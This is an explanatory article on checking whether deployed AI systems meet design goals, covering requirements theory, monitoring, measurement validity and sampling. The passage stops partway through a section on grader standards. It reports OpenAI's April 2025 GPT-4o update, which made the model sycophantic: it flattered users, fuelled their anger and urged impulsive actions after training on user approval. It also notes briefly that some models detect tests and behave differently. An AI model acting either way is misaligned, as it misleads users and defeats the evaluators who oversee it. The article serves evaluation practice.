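# Using real-world evaluation to check whether an AI system met its design goals

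## What it means to check a design goal in real use

Real-world evaluation means measuring an AI system in use, with its real users and in its real setting. Live pilots count because the people in them use the system for real purposes. Developers, buyers and regulators use real-world evaluation to find out whether a system met its design goals, which are the results or behaviours its makers intended. A goal may concern the system itself, such as a chatbot that flatters people less than its predecessor did, or the system's effects, such as fewer medical errors in a clinic or fewer road crashes.

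In an invented example, a government agency puts a chatbot called the benefits assistant on its website to advise people on welfare benefits. Its makers have three goals: it gives accurate answers (G1), people who use it get their claims settled faster (G2), and it never discloses one person's records to another (G3). If the assistant passes every test the agency runs before launch, that is good news, but it doesn't settle whether the assistant meets any of the three goals. An old piece of software theory explains why.

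### Specifications and the world they depend on

Engineers call it verification when they check that a system matches its specification, the description of how it should behave, and validation when they check that the system serves its purpose in use. Suppose the specification tells the benefits assistant to answer only from the agency's rulebook. The assistant passes verification if it does so, and passes validation if claimants end up well advised. Some authors define the two terms differently. In *What are requirements?*, a draft textbook chapter, Easterbrook (2004) uses verification for checking both that the program satisfies its specification and that the specification would deliver what people want if certain assumptions about the world held. Validation then means checking whether the engineers understood the wants and the world correctly. Under either definition, part of the work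 is examining the world rather than the system.

The theory comes from requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is for. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, define a requirement as a relationship that the customer wants to bring about in the world outside the machine. A specification describes the machine's behaviour at its boundary with that world. Their example is a turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants nobody to enter without paying, but the software cannot detect anyone entering. It can register coins and pushes on the barrier, and lock and unlock the barrier. A specification written in those terms keeps non-payers out only if certain facts outside the software's control are true, for instance that nobody gets in without pushing and that nobody can push a locked barrier.

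Two years later, in a paper called "Four dark corners of requirements engineering", Zave and Jackson put the relation into a formula:

S, K ⊢ R

*Requirements Problem and Solution Concepts for Adaptive Systems Engineering* (Jureta, 2015) quotes the five conditions under which Zave and Jackson would call requirements work finished. The conditions relate a set of requirements R, a specification S, and a set of statements about the world K. The customer accepts R as a full statement of what they want. Each statement in K is true of the environment. S mentions only what the machine can sense or control, and never the future. There is a proof of R from S and K. There is also a proof that S and K are consistent, because in classical logic a contradiction proves anything. K describes the environment, and Zave later wrote of requirements that "the environment is not the most important thing--it is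 the only thing". Most of the conditions are strict, but Zave and Jackson call the check on K informal, so the proof of R is only as good as somebody's knowledge of the world.

An air accident shows how a system can satisfy S and still fail to meet R. Reverse thrust slows an aircraft after landing but is dangerous in flight, so in Easterbrook's simplified account the requirement is that pilots have it only when the aircraft is moving on the runway, and always have it then. Software cannot sense whether the aircraft is moving on the runway, but sensors can send pulses when the wheels turn, so the specification enables reverse thrust if and only if the pulses are on. K must therefore include the statement that the wheels turn if and only if the aircraft is moving on the runway. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt touched down very lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. The flight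 computer failed to detect the touchdown, the pilot could not engage reverse thrust, and the aircraft overshot the runway, crashed and caught fire, killing two people. Other factors contributed, but on this account the software met its specification. K was false for that landing, and no amount of testing the software against S could have revealed that.

For the benefits assistant, K consists mostly of assumptions about people and offices: claimants describe their circumstances correctly, they read past the first line of the answer, the rulebook is up to date, and staff act on a well-completed form. Any of these can fail even when every answer meets the specification. In their lecture slides *A reference model for requirements engineering*, Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023) advise weighing, for each assumption, how likely it is to fail against how serious the failure would be. This is also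 a sensible way to decide what to measure after launch, since nobody can check every assumption with equal care.

Machine learning makes this check harder because S itself becomes unclear. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, explain that a learned system gets its behaviour from data, so much of its specification is never written down and many of its assumptions are implicit in the training examples. They tested a simulated car with a learned pedestrian detector in systematically varied scenes. It failed to brake properly in cases that included child pedestrians, people crossing from left to right, and bad weather. After such a failure, the makers can change the system, state the requirement more precisely, or document the broken assumption and so limit where the car may drive, as with extreme fog. Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim that their search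 finds every failure, since it varies only the factors that somebody thought to include, and real streets contain others.

In real-world evaluation, evaluators can measure R in the formula directly, for example by timing claims, or check K, for example by asking claimants what they took an answer to mean. Measuring R settles whether the makers met the goal. But a bad result on R alone gives the makers little idea what to fix, and checking K can help them find out.

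### Intended, embodied and realised values

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel draws a related distinction between intended, embodied and realised values, where values are things such as safety and fairness. Intended values are those the designers aim at. A system embodies a value if its designers aimed at it and the design promotes it when people use the system properly. Realised values are those that come about in use. A badly designed pacemaker is meant to promote its patient's well-being but does not embody that value. A self-driving car may embody safety and still kill someone through misuse or freak circumstances. A recommender system may shut its users into echo chambers, which its designers never intended.

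The intended value corresponds roughly to R in the formula, the embodied value to what S delivers when K is true, and the realised value to what people actually get, whether or not K is true. The fix depends on where the gap is. If the design embodies the intended value but use does not realise it, changing how people use the system may be enough. If the design never embodied the intended value, the designers have to change the design. If the problem is one nobody had considered, they need a new goal.

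Real-world evaluation observes only realised values. Judging the design also requires deciding whether people used the system properly, which is much harder for a chatbot than for a pacemaker. As Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*, makers often design generative systems to be open-ended, with no fixed list of uses. Suppose a claimant asks the benefits assistant about a dispute with a landlord and gets bad advice. The agency can honestly say whether this was improper use or a failed design only if it decided beforehand what the assistant was for. Otherwise, it could label any bad outcome "misuse" afterwards, and no result would count as missing a goal.

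### Why tests before release leave the question open

Tests may not show how an AI system will behave once people use it. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), observe that developers run most evaluations before release, in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use. The same input can also produce different outputs, so a system that answers a test question well once may not do so again. And some models can detect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently outside the test.

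Evaluations can also miss how people use a system. Weidinger and colleagues cite a count from December 2023 in which fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context. The count is three years old, but their example of AI-written computer code illustrates the problem. The code can work, and so pass an automatic test, even though users frequently misunderstand and misapply it.

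What people do with an AI system's output also depends on the work they use it for. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (Jabbour, Chang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the output may be one piece of evidence among many, or a draft decision that a person then confirms or revises. The same error rate can cause very different harm in the two cases. The paper suggests shadowing studies as one way to start, in which practitioners can see and assess the system's output but nobody acts on it directly.

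A model's performance in use also depends on the software around it. Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* describes the PeopleLens, a pair of smart glasses that uses spatial sound to tell blind children who is near them and where. Its developers combined a state-of-the-art model for locating people in an image with a face recogniser that had scored above 90% accuracy. The combined system recognised 10% of the people present when tested on realistic data, in which people did not always face the camera.

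That 10% came from a dataset, though, not from children wearing the glasses, so better tests before release can close part of the gap with little effort. But the dataset could not show how errors affected wearers. When the glasses missed someone because the camera was pointing at a chest, the wearer could respond to the feedback by looking up, which corrected the error. Wearers were badly confused, however, when the glasses announced someone who had already left. A plain accuracy score counts both mistakes equally. Microsoft concluded that its assessments should concentrate on the false announcements.

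### How NIST divides up monitoring after release

Rao and colleagues define "post-deployment" as the period after a system enters at least partial working operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement, continuous or not. They give post-deployment monitoring three purposes: to validate that a system operates reliably and as expected in real-world use, to track unforeseen outputs and drift (change over time), and to identify unexpected consequences of putting AI into new or changing contexts. Only validation starts from a stated goal. The other two purposes involve looking for problems that no goal describes, which an agency will miss if it measures only G1 to G3.

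They also sort monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question.

| Category | NIST's question | A version for the benefits assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | How many answers match the current rules? |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Does the chat stay up on the busiest day of the month? |
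| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Do claimants understand what it tells them? |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Can a stranger extract someone's records? |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Does the agency store chats as the law requires? |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Do more eligible people receive support? |

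The report's main finding is that best practices, validated methods and even shared terms for this work are still "nascent". It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops, held in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts as well as specialists from more than ten federal agencies. One participant complained that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Others said they lacked reliable reference answers for grading outputs, or agreed baselines for measuring decline. Rao and colleagues collected expert opinion from the workshops but did not test any method themselves. Their report is good evidence that practitioners lack agreed methods, but weaker evidence that usable methods do not exist, and it acknowledges that people in the field may be overlooking relevant research from outside AI.

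The categories are a useful checklist of where to look, but they help less with G2. This is because Rao and colleagues cover only the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, while how fast an office settles claims depends mostly on the office.

### Three questions that need different evidence

It works better to divide design goals by the kind of evidence needed to check them. The three questions are whether the system behaves as intended, whether that behaviour produces the intended result, and whether the system avoids the harms it was meant to avoid. For the benefits assistant, these are G1, G2 and G3. Answering one of these questions helps little in answering the others.

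G1 is a matter of reading conversations. Evaluators draw a sample, compare the answers with the rules, and count.

Reading conversations cannot show whether the assistant met G2. The assistant could be right every time and claims could still take as long as before, if the makers' K was wrong and the delay came from the backlog rather than the forms. Claims could also speed up in the month of the launch because the agency had just hired forty caseworkers. To credit the assistant, evaluators need a comparison that estimates how long the same claims would have taken without it.

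G3 is also hard to check because violations may be rare. Suppose the assistant discloses a stranger's records once in every 100,000 conversations. Evaluators who read 1,000 conversations would have about a 99% chance of finding no leaks, but at a million conversations a year the agency would have around ten. Medical researchers have long faced this problem. Weidinger and colleagues recount that, after trials had shown that COVID-19 vaccines prevented illness, reports to a US database of adverse events helped reveal cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle. Males aged 12 to 17 were most affected, and the finding led to a warning and a changed dosage recommendation for them.

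## Stating a goal so that evidence could show it was missed

The makers of the benefits assistant want it to give accurate answers, get claims settled faster and keep people's records private. They didn't specify beforehand what would count as missing these goals, so they can explain away any result. If 7% of answers are wrong, they can say that 93% is accurate enough for such a complicated subject. If claims take as long as before, they can point to claimants who finished sooner, or say that the gains will come later. If the assistant shows someone a stranger's records, they can call it an isolated incident in a system that generally protects privacy. They may sincerely believe all of these explanations.

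The agency therefore rewrites the goals with numbers:

- G1: at most 2% of the assistant's answers are materially wrong.
- G2: the assistant gets claims settled three days sooner on average.
- G3: fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations disclose another person's records.

These are better, but people can still dispute which answers count, what "materially" means, and what baseline to use when judging whether the claims came sooner.

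### What to settle before the results come in

To prevent those arguments, the agency names each goal and, before anyone sees results, writes down the population, the measure, the comparator, the threshold, the time window, and the decision that follows if the assistant misses the goal.

| | G1 (accuracy) | G2 (faster claims) | G3 (no disclosure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Answers to the public's questions about benefits | New claims by people offered the assistant | All conversations |
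| Measure | Share that caseworkers judge materially wrong under that day's rules | Days from submission to settlement | Confirmed disclosures per conversation |
| Comparator | A fixed limit, with the telephone line's error rate for context | Similar claims in the same months without the assistant | A fixed limit |
| Threshold | At most 2% | At least three days sooner on average | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 |
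| Time window | First three months | Claims submitted in the first six months, followed until settled | First year |
| Decision if missed | Restrict the assistant to topics it handles well | Stop paying to expand it | Cut off its access to records |

Most of these entries rule out a particular excuse. If the goal names the population, the makers can't later blame a poor result on misuse. Naming the time window also prevents them from waiting for a good month. G2 covers everyone offered the assistant because the people who choose to use it may be the organised ones, whose claims would have been settled quickly anyway. It also follows every claim until it is settled, because stopping after six months and averaging only the settled claims would leave out the slowest ones.

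The agency should set the threshold by deciding what error rate would make it restrict the assistant, and write that figure down. If no error rate would make it do so, G1 will not affect the decision, however precisely it is worded. The agency must also say how sure it needs to be about the error rate. If caseworkers find 8 errors in a sample of 500 answers, the sample's error rate is 1.6%, but the rate across all answers could still be above 2%.

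The UK government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* advises departments to consult evaluation specialists as early as possible when designing an intervention. Early advice matters because the agency cannot fill in some of these entries later. For example, once every claimant has the assistant, there are no similar claims without it to use for comparison.

### From goals to questions to metrics

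Evaluators still need to decide what to measure, a problem software engineers faced decades ago. According to Queen Mary University of London's *Measurement Frameworks and Standards*, many software measurement programmes failed because their objectives were poorly defined or did not exist. Victor Basili and colleagues at the University of Maryland responded with the goal-question-metric method. Managers first set a goal, then refine it into questions they can answer with numbers, and only then decide which data to collect. Teams often start instead with whatever data the system already logs.

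The University of Maryland's *Goal/Question/Metric Paradigm* specifies a goal by its object of study, focus, point of view and purpose, all relative to a particular environment. For G1, the object is the assistant's answers and the focus is their correctness. The point of view is the claimant's, the purpose is to decide whether to restrict the assistant, and the environment is the agency's public website. The questions might be how often an answer misstates a rule, how often it omits a condition that affects the person's entitlement, and whether errors cluster in particular benefits. Each question leads to a count or a rate.

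An answer can pass or fail depending on whose point of view is used to judge it. A lawyer might pass an answer that states the law correctly but puts an important exception in the fourth paragraph. A claimant who stops reading after the first line will wrongly conclude that they don't qualify. If G1 is written from the claimant's point of view, that answer is an error.

Basili, who invented the method, writes with Heidrich and colleagues (2014) that it has proved useful in many industrial settings but does not itself link a software team's measurement goals to the aims of the wider organisation. The benefits assistant could meet G1, G2 and G3 without changing the number of eligible people who receive support. If the agency's minister cares about that number, the agency has left out a goal, and measuring the other three carefully won't reveal the omission.

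Deriving evaluation criteria from goals can also waste effort if nobody looks at real output first. *Case Study* (Husain, 2026) describes a lesson planner built for Nova Escola, a Brazilian education nonprofit. Lucas Machado Rocha wrote a rubric for judging the planner before studying its errors. The planner never failed most of the criteria, so the team spent time labelling data it did not need.

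Evaluators can base their criteria on errors they have seen and still settle everything before the results are in, if they use different data for each step. They can read a few hundred pilot conversations and write the criteria with the assistant's errors in mind. Then they freeze the criteria and use conversations that nobody has yet read to judge whether the assistant met its goal.

### What "materially wrong" means

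G1 depends on a phrase that two reasonable caseworkers could read differently. Social scientists have long had this trouble with concepts such as democracy and ideology, and Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluators of generative AI should borrow methods from the social sciences. The paper separates four levels. The background concept is the full range of meanings people give a term. The systematised concept is one explicit definition, tied to things people can observe. The instruments are the procedures for measuring it, such as guidelines for human graders. The measurements are the resulting numbers.

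The running example is text that demeans social groups. Evaluators first choose which groups to consider, then adopt a definition, then look to fields such as sociolinguistics for observable signs, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. They score an output by counting how often each pattern occurs and adding up the counts. These steps are all part of the definition, and evaluators decide who will do the counting only after completing them. Sociolinguists know the patterns, members of the groups may notice things that others miss, and crowdworkers cost less but may need more training.

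For the benefits assistant, the background concept includes false statements, omissions, outdated rules and answers that are true but misleading. The agency might narrow it by counting an answer as materially wrong if a claimant who followed it would lose money they are entitled to, claim money they are not entitled to, or miss a deadline. These are three yes-or-no indicators, and a single yes makes the answer materially wrong. The instrument is then two caseworkers with written guidelines, examples, counterexamples and a rule for settling disagreements.

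Separating the definition from the grading method lets more people take part. A claimants' charity can object that the definition ignores answers that frighten people out of claiming, without knowing how the grading works. If the agency had gone straight to an automatic grader, that choice would have been hidden in the grader's instructions.

Evaluators then have to ask whether the number means what they think it means. Nobody has a perfect list of wrong answers to check it against, so Wallach and colleagues recommend gathering several kinds of evidence. They name seven, which the agency could apply to G1 like this:

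| Kind of validity | A question about G1's error rate |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the definition and guidelines look reasonable to caseworkers and claimants? |
| Content | Do they cover every kind of harmful error, including omissions? |
| Convergent | Does the rate agree with another measure of wrong advice, such as a lawyer's separate review? |
| Discriminant | Does the rate stay the same when only the politeness or length of the answers changes? |
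| Predictive | Do claimants who received wrong answers go on to have more claims refused? |
| Hypothesis | Does the rate move as existing knowledge suggests, for instance upwards after a rule change? |
| Consequential | What will the makers do to the assistant once they know the agency judges it by this number? |

A measure that works for housing benefit may not work for disability benefits, where entitlement depends more on judgement, so evaluators need to check it again. Wallach and colleagues argue for their procedure but do not report a trial of it. The full procedure would be excessive for a minor feature, but it seems worthwhile when an agency will use the resulting number to decide whether to restrict its assistant.

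### From answers to outcomes

G2 adds a difficulty because the assistant does not settle claims itself. Its makers assume that if it tells claimants which documents they need, claimants will send complete forms, caseworkers will then write back with fewer queries, and claims will settle sooner. The steps after the first depend on how people and offices behave, and evaluators can check them one by one.

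The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) organises evaluation around such a chain. The center, a think tank, convened 30 experts from computing, economics and development to agree on common practices for AI tools in poorer countries. The Playbook has four levels:

1. Does the AI system perform as intended?
2. Does the product engage and retain users?
3. Does it change what users think, feel and do?
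4. Does it improve the outcome that matters, such as learning, health or income?

The Playbook sets a minimum at each level. Before deployment, for example, teams should set a pass mark for each criterion and test the system on at least 30 to 50 model questions. That is a sensible minimum for a small charity, but far too few questions to check G1. A system with a 4% error rate, twice the limit, would answer all 50 questions correctly about 13% of the time.

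Digital Green's FarmerChat shows how much a team can learn before the final level of evaluation. This AI service has advised about 1.6 million farmers in six countries on crops, livestock and pests. According to the Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, which Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote, further training raised the model's average recall on one crop-advice test from 0.26 to above 0.5, so it found a larger share of the correct responses. Removing a lengthy registration process improved sign-up completion by 21%. In a Kenyan survey, about seven in ten users reported acting on the advice. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that farmers had better harvests or higher incomes. A farmer can act on bad advice, and people in surveys may overstate what they did. Digital Green is now running randomised trials to find out whether farmers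 benefited, and the survey helped justify paying for them.

The Playbook's introduction, *About this playbook*, presents the levels as a logical progression because people are unlikely to keep using a system that performs badly, and outcomes are unlikely to improve if people stop using it. That fits a tutoring app, which students need to use repeatedly, but it fits the benefits assistant less well. A claimant who gets the right answer the first time has no need to return, so repeated visits may mean that the claimant is lost. The FarmerChat account mentions the same ambiguity. Users who engaged with visual stories had longer sessions, which might mean they were interested or confused. An agency that copied the second level without adapting it could reward the assistant's makers for confusing people.

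Teams don't always follow the levels in order. Fuletra and You (2026), in *How AI evaluation works in practice*, interviewed organisations building AI tools for health, justice and public services, and found that they often began with whichever question worried them most. RightWalk Foundation, which was making a government apprenticeship portal easier to use, first asked whether people would engage with an AI agent at all. For the benefits assistant, G3 probably comes first, since one leak could end the project.

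Many of these organisations also relied on proxies for impact because the real outcomes take years to appear. Adalat AI, which works on court backlogs in India, uses productivity gains as a proxy for better justice. These gains may be a reasonable guide for developing a young product, but they are weak evidence that it met its goal, because a court can process cases faster without deciding them any better.

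In December 2026 the Center for Global Development published a set of case studies because organisations using the Playbook had asked to see how their peers were applying it. *How Five Organizations Evaluate Their AI Tools* introduces the case studies.

### Whose priorities become measures

So far the agency has chosen all the goals itself, and claimants might choose different ones. For example, they might be most annoyed by having to repeat to a caseworker everything they have already told the assistant, and an evaluation based on G1 to G3 would miss that problem.

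Two related proposals from 2026 try to turn the concerns of people outside the development team into measures. *CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2026) sets out a six-stage process for a single deployment. Evaluators ask the people affected what matters to them, plan the evaluation, run it, analyse the evidence, report back in plain language, and keep monitoring. Each stage produces a document that the next stage uses, so a reader can trace any number back to the concern that prompted it.

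One example is a school that fears over-reliance on a chatbot. In the first stage, teachers, school leaders and others turn the fear into a named concept, which is that teachers and students might defer to the chatbot instead of using their own judgement. Evaluators then look for behaviour that would show this happening, such as how often a teacher checks AI-generated quizzes against what the class is supposed to learn.

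Briggs, Westling and Skeadas, in *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning*, break the example into individual tasks. In one, a student takes a grammar quiz through the AI tool, and evaluators examine how the student responds when the tool marks a correct answer as wrong. A student who challenges the tool is using their own judgement, while one who routinely accepts its marking is over-relying on it. Evaluators turn questions such as whether the student challenged the tool into yes-or-no criteria so they can combine results from many classrooms.

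Some of the meaning can get lost at that last step. One suggested criterion is whether the student asked the tool if their answers were correct. But Briggs and colleagues consider it reasonable to check an uncertain answer occasionally, and see routine deference as over-reliance. A "yes" could describe either behavior, so evaluators would need another criterion for what the student did with the reply.

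The second proposal, FRAME, is an organisation based at Virginia State University, and the CIRCLE work took place within it. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, describe two pieces of shared infrastructure that FRAME is developing. The first is a "testing sandbox", in which large panels of remote participants carry out realistic tasks with commercial AI systems. Software logs whether participants used the AI, overrode it or gave up, and scripted chatbot sessions run through the same scenarios for comparison. The second is a "metrics hub", which converts these records into six families of indicators covering usage, interaction patterns, differences between groups, signs of harm, value to organisations and wider social effects.

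CIRCLE is better suited to discovering that claimants hate repeating themselves, because it starts with the people in one setting. But its designers admit that it is slow and needs specialists, and that many teams may be unable to use it alone. FRAME spreads the cost and makes results comparable between organisations. But it studies panel members doing set tasks, and someone paid to imagine applying for housing benefit may behave differently from someone who needs it to pay the rent. The agency could use FRAME's indicators to draft its goals, but it would still have to check them with its own claimants.

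Both proposals are still supported mostly by argument, since the school is hypothetical and FRAME is still building its infrastructure. But they include a sound criticism of existing numbers. Schwartz and Waters give the example of an "11% hallucination rate", a measure of how often a model invents facts. They point out that such a figure rarely comes with an explanation of 11% of what, for whom, or under which conditions.

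### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company can publish a goal and test its system extensively, yet still have nothing in place that would show it had missed the goal. This happened to OpenAI with GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail how an update then made the model noticeably more sycophantic.

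The problem began in training, where OpenAI uses reinforcement learning. A model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It also changed the use of memory and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

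OpenAI then reviewed the update before launch. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on stored test questions without real users, generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test comparing the new version with the existing one, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but no evaluation in the launch process tracked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' unease because the evaluation and A/B test results were good.

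The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

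OpenAI had used user approval as a proxy for the goal. Approval is often a reasonable proxy for helpfulness, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. For sycophancy it is one of the worst, because people tend to like flattery, so the score can rise as the model moves further from the goal. The measure lacked discriminant validity, meaning that it did not distinguish useful answers from pleasing ones. Thumbs ratings were also used both in training and among the measures in the A/B test. A test that uses the same signal as the training is unlikely to reveal that signal's flaws.

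It would not have been hard for OpenAI to write a testable version of the goal. Evaluators could have collected a few hundred conversations in which users state a false belief or propose a reckless plan, and counted how often the old and new models endorsed it. If the new model did so more often, OpenAI would have delayed the launch. This test would not have caught every problem, but it would have measured the behaviour OpenAI had warned about in its Model Spec.

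OpenAI afterwards added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It said that problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality could now block a launch, even if the only evidence was proxy measures or qualitative signals and A/B tests looked good. It planned an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers try some models early, and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That is probably an improvement, since people may tire of flattery, but a person can stay satisfied for years with a chatbot that never disagrees with them. Neither statement gives a level of sycophancy that would stop a launch, so outsiders could not use them to tell whether a later model had met the goal.

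### Side effects, subgroups and goals that move

OpenAI also observed in its first statement that desirable qualities, such as being supportive, can have unintended side effects. The benefits assistant's goals have the same problem. The makers could meet G1 by having the assistant refuse every difficult question, and G3 by having it refuse to discuss anyone's records, including the claimant's own. Claims could settle three days sooner because caseworkers were refusing them faster.

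The usual protection is a guardrail measure, a second number that must not get worse while the first improves. For G1, it could be the share of questions the assistant answers, and for G2, the share of decisions that claimants successfully appeal. The agency has to set these limits in advance too, because they determine how much of one benefit it will trade for another. Otherwise, if claims take four fewer days but successful appeals rise by a fifth, people will judge the trade by whether they want the project to succeed.

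An average can also hide a group for whom the system fails. Suppose 90% of the assistant's answers are in English, with an error rate of 1%, and the other 10% are in other languages, with an error rate of 11%. The overall rate is exactly 2%, so the assistant meets G1 despite failing people who don't write in English. A separate ceiling of perhaps 4% for each main group would expose this.

The agency should name only a few such groups, and name them beforehand. Each group needs a large enough sample of its own, which costs money. And if evaluators run independent checks on 20 groups where nothing is wrong, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, they have about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

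People may also be tempted to change the goal after seeing the results. Suppose the assistant's error rate is 3.5%. Someone notices that many of the errors concern a benefit that the government will abolish next year, and excluding answers about that benefit lowers the rate to 1.9%. The exclusion may be reasonable, but nobody would have looked for answers to exclude if the first figure had been 1.9%, so only bad results are adjusted in this way.

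Goals sometimes need revising, since rules change and measures turn out to have flaws. Schwartz and colleagues expect evaluators to adjust their metrics and sampling plans when recruitment falls short or people use a system in unexpected ways, and ask them to document every departure from the plan. The agency could also report the result against the original goal, explain the change, and test the revised goal only on conversations that take place afterwards. In this example, the assistant missed G1, and it may or may not meet the revised goal next quarter.

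### Goals that resist numbers

Some people will object that this approach favours whatever is easy to count. The agency might want its assistant to treat claimants with respect, but no formula for respect is likely to satisfy anyone. If the agency can measure speed but not respect, its managers will attend to speed.

The objection is right about the danger, but evidence can show that a goal was missed even if the goal isn't a number. The agency can decide in advance who will judge, what they will read and what question they will answer. Every month, a panel of claimants and caseworkers might read 60 randomly chosen conversations, and each member would note, with reasons, any in which the assistant talked down to someone or treated them as a suspect. If most of the panel independently object to the same kind of reply, the assistant has missed the goal and its makers must change the assistant.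 This involves some counting, but the evidence is human judgement, and the panel can notice forms of disrespect that nobody had listed.

Organisations in specialised fields already depend on this kind of judgement. Fuletra and You report that, until recently, doctors at Intelehealth, a telemedicine nonprofit, reviewed most of the diagnoses and treatments its AI tool suggested, and that the organisation treats how much the doctors have to edit as a sign of quality and safety. The teams they interviewed said that expert review was slow, expensive and hard to expand, but unavoidable where the stakes were high.

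OpenAI's expert testers had part of this arrangement. They were experienced, they spent significant time with the model, and their unease turned out to be justified. But nobody had asked them specifically about sycophancy, and there was no rule for what to do if they were uneasy while the metrics looked good. This one case doesn't show that testers' hunches should always override the metrics, because OpenAI does not report how often their misgivings about other updates came to nothing. A company that gave every uneasy tester a veto might block many good updates. It could find out whether this was likely by recording each tester's judgement before launch and comparing it with how the model then behaves in use.

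## Measuring how often a deployed system behaves as intended

The accuracy goal for the benefits assistant, G1, allows at most 2% of its answers to be materially wrong. If the assistant gives 300,000 answers in its first three months, caseworkers cannot read them all, so the agency samples its production traffic, the real requests people send and the responses they receive. A grader, which can be a person or another AI model, labels each sampled answer as acceptable or wrong. Caseworkers check how often the grader makes mistakes, and the agency then estimates the error rate across all 300,000 answers. Because the 2% limit is so tight, a small mistake at any of these steps can make the assistant appear to have met the goal when it did not.

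### Choosing the traffic

The agency first has to decide whether to count wrong answers or the claimants who receive them. If 2% of answers are wrong, errors occur at random and each claimant asks five questions, then nearly 10% of claimants get at least one wrong answer. G1 is about answers, but the agency should publish both figures. Pinterest, the image-sharing site, faces a similar choice when it measures how much content breaks its rules. Because a harmful post may get a million views or none, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) measures the share of views that went to such content rather than the share of posts.

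The agency also has to say what it left out. For example, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) covers messages on consumer plans but excludes OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and its products for companies and schools. As OpenAI points out, it therefore understates use at work and in education. Some exclusions are harmless, such as removing the agency's own test conversations, but others remove the worst cases. Suppose 5% of the assistant's answers have incomplete logs because the chat crashed, and the agency drops them. If the error rate is 1.5% among the remaining answers and 20% among the dropped ones, the overall rate is 2.4% and the assistant has missed G1. The agency should therefore report how many answers each exclusion removed and have someone read a few of them.

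### Random and stratified samples

In a simple random sample, every answer has the same chance of selection, so the sample's error rate can be used to estimate the error rate in the traffic. With 500 answers and a true rate of 2%, the 95% confidence interval extends about 1.2 percentage points on either side of the estimate. Halving that margin takes four times as many answers.

A stratified sample divides the traffic into groups and draws a chosen number from each. In the earlier example, 90% of answers were in English with an error rate of 1%, and 10% were in other languages with an error rate of 11%. A random sample of 500 would contain only about 50 answers in other languages, and the interval for that group's error rate would be almost 9 points either side. If the agency draws 250 from each group, the interval shrinks to about 4 points either side. The overall estimate is about as precise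 as with the random sample, because more of the sampled answers come from the group with more errors.

The agency must then weight each group's error rate by that group's share of the traffic. A plain average of the stratified sample would give an error rate of 6%, but the correct figure is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%.

Pinterest takes the idea further because the violations it counts are rare. An existing safety model gives each post a risk score, and the sampling favours posts with many views and high scores. A small minimum weight gives every post some chance of selection. Dobi and colleagues then weight each sampled post by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a post that was ten times as likely to be sampled counts a tenth as much. A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. Over a year of daily use, samples drawn this way contained 6 to 11 times as many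 violations as samples weighted by views alone.

Relying too heavily on the scores when sampling can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues found that moderate use of the scores narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Raising the scores to the fourth power, which concentrated sampling on the riskiest posts, made the interval almost three times as wide as it was with moderate use. A few low-scoring posts then carried most of the weight, so the estimate depended on whether the sample happened to include them.

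### Writing a standard the grader can use

The grader needs a written standard, such as the one an earlier section gave for "materially wrong". An AI grader can apply such a standard to thousands of answers overnight, but it can record only the kinds of failure that the standard includes.

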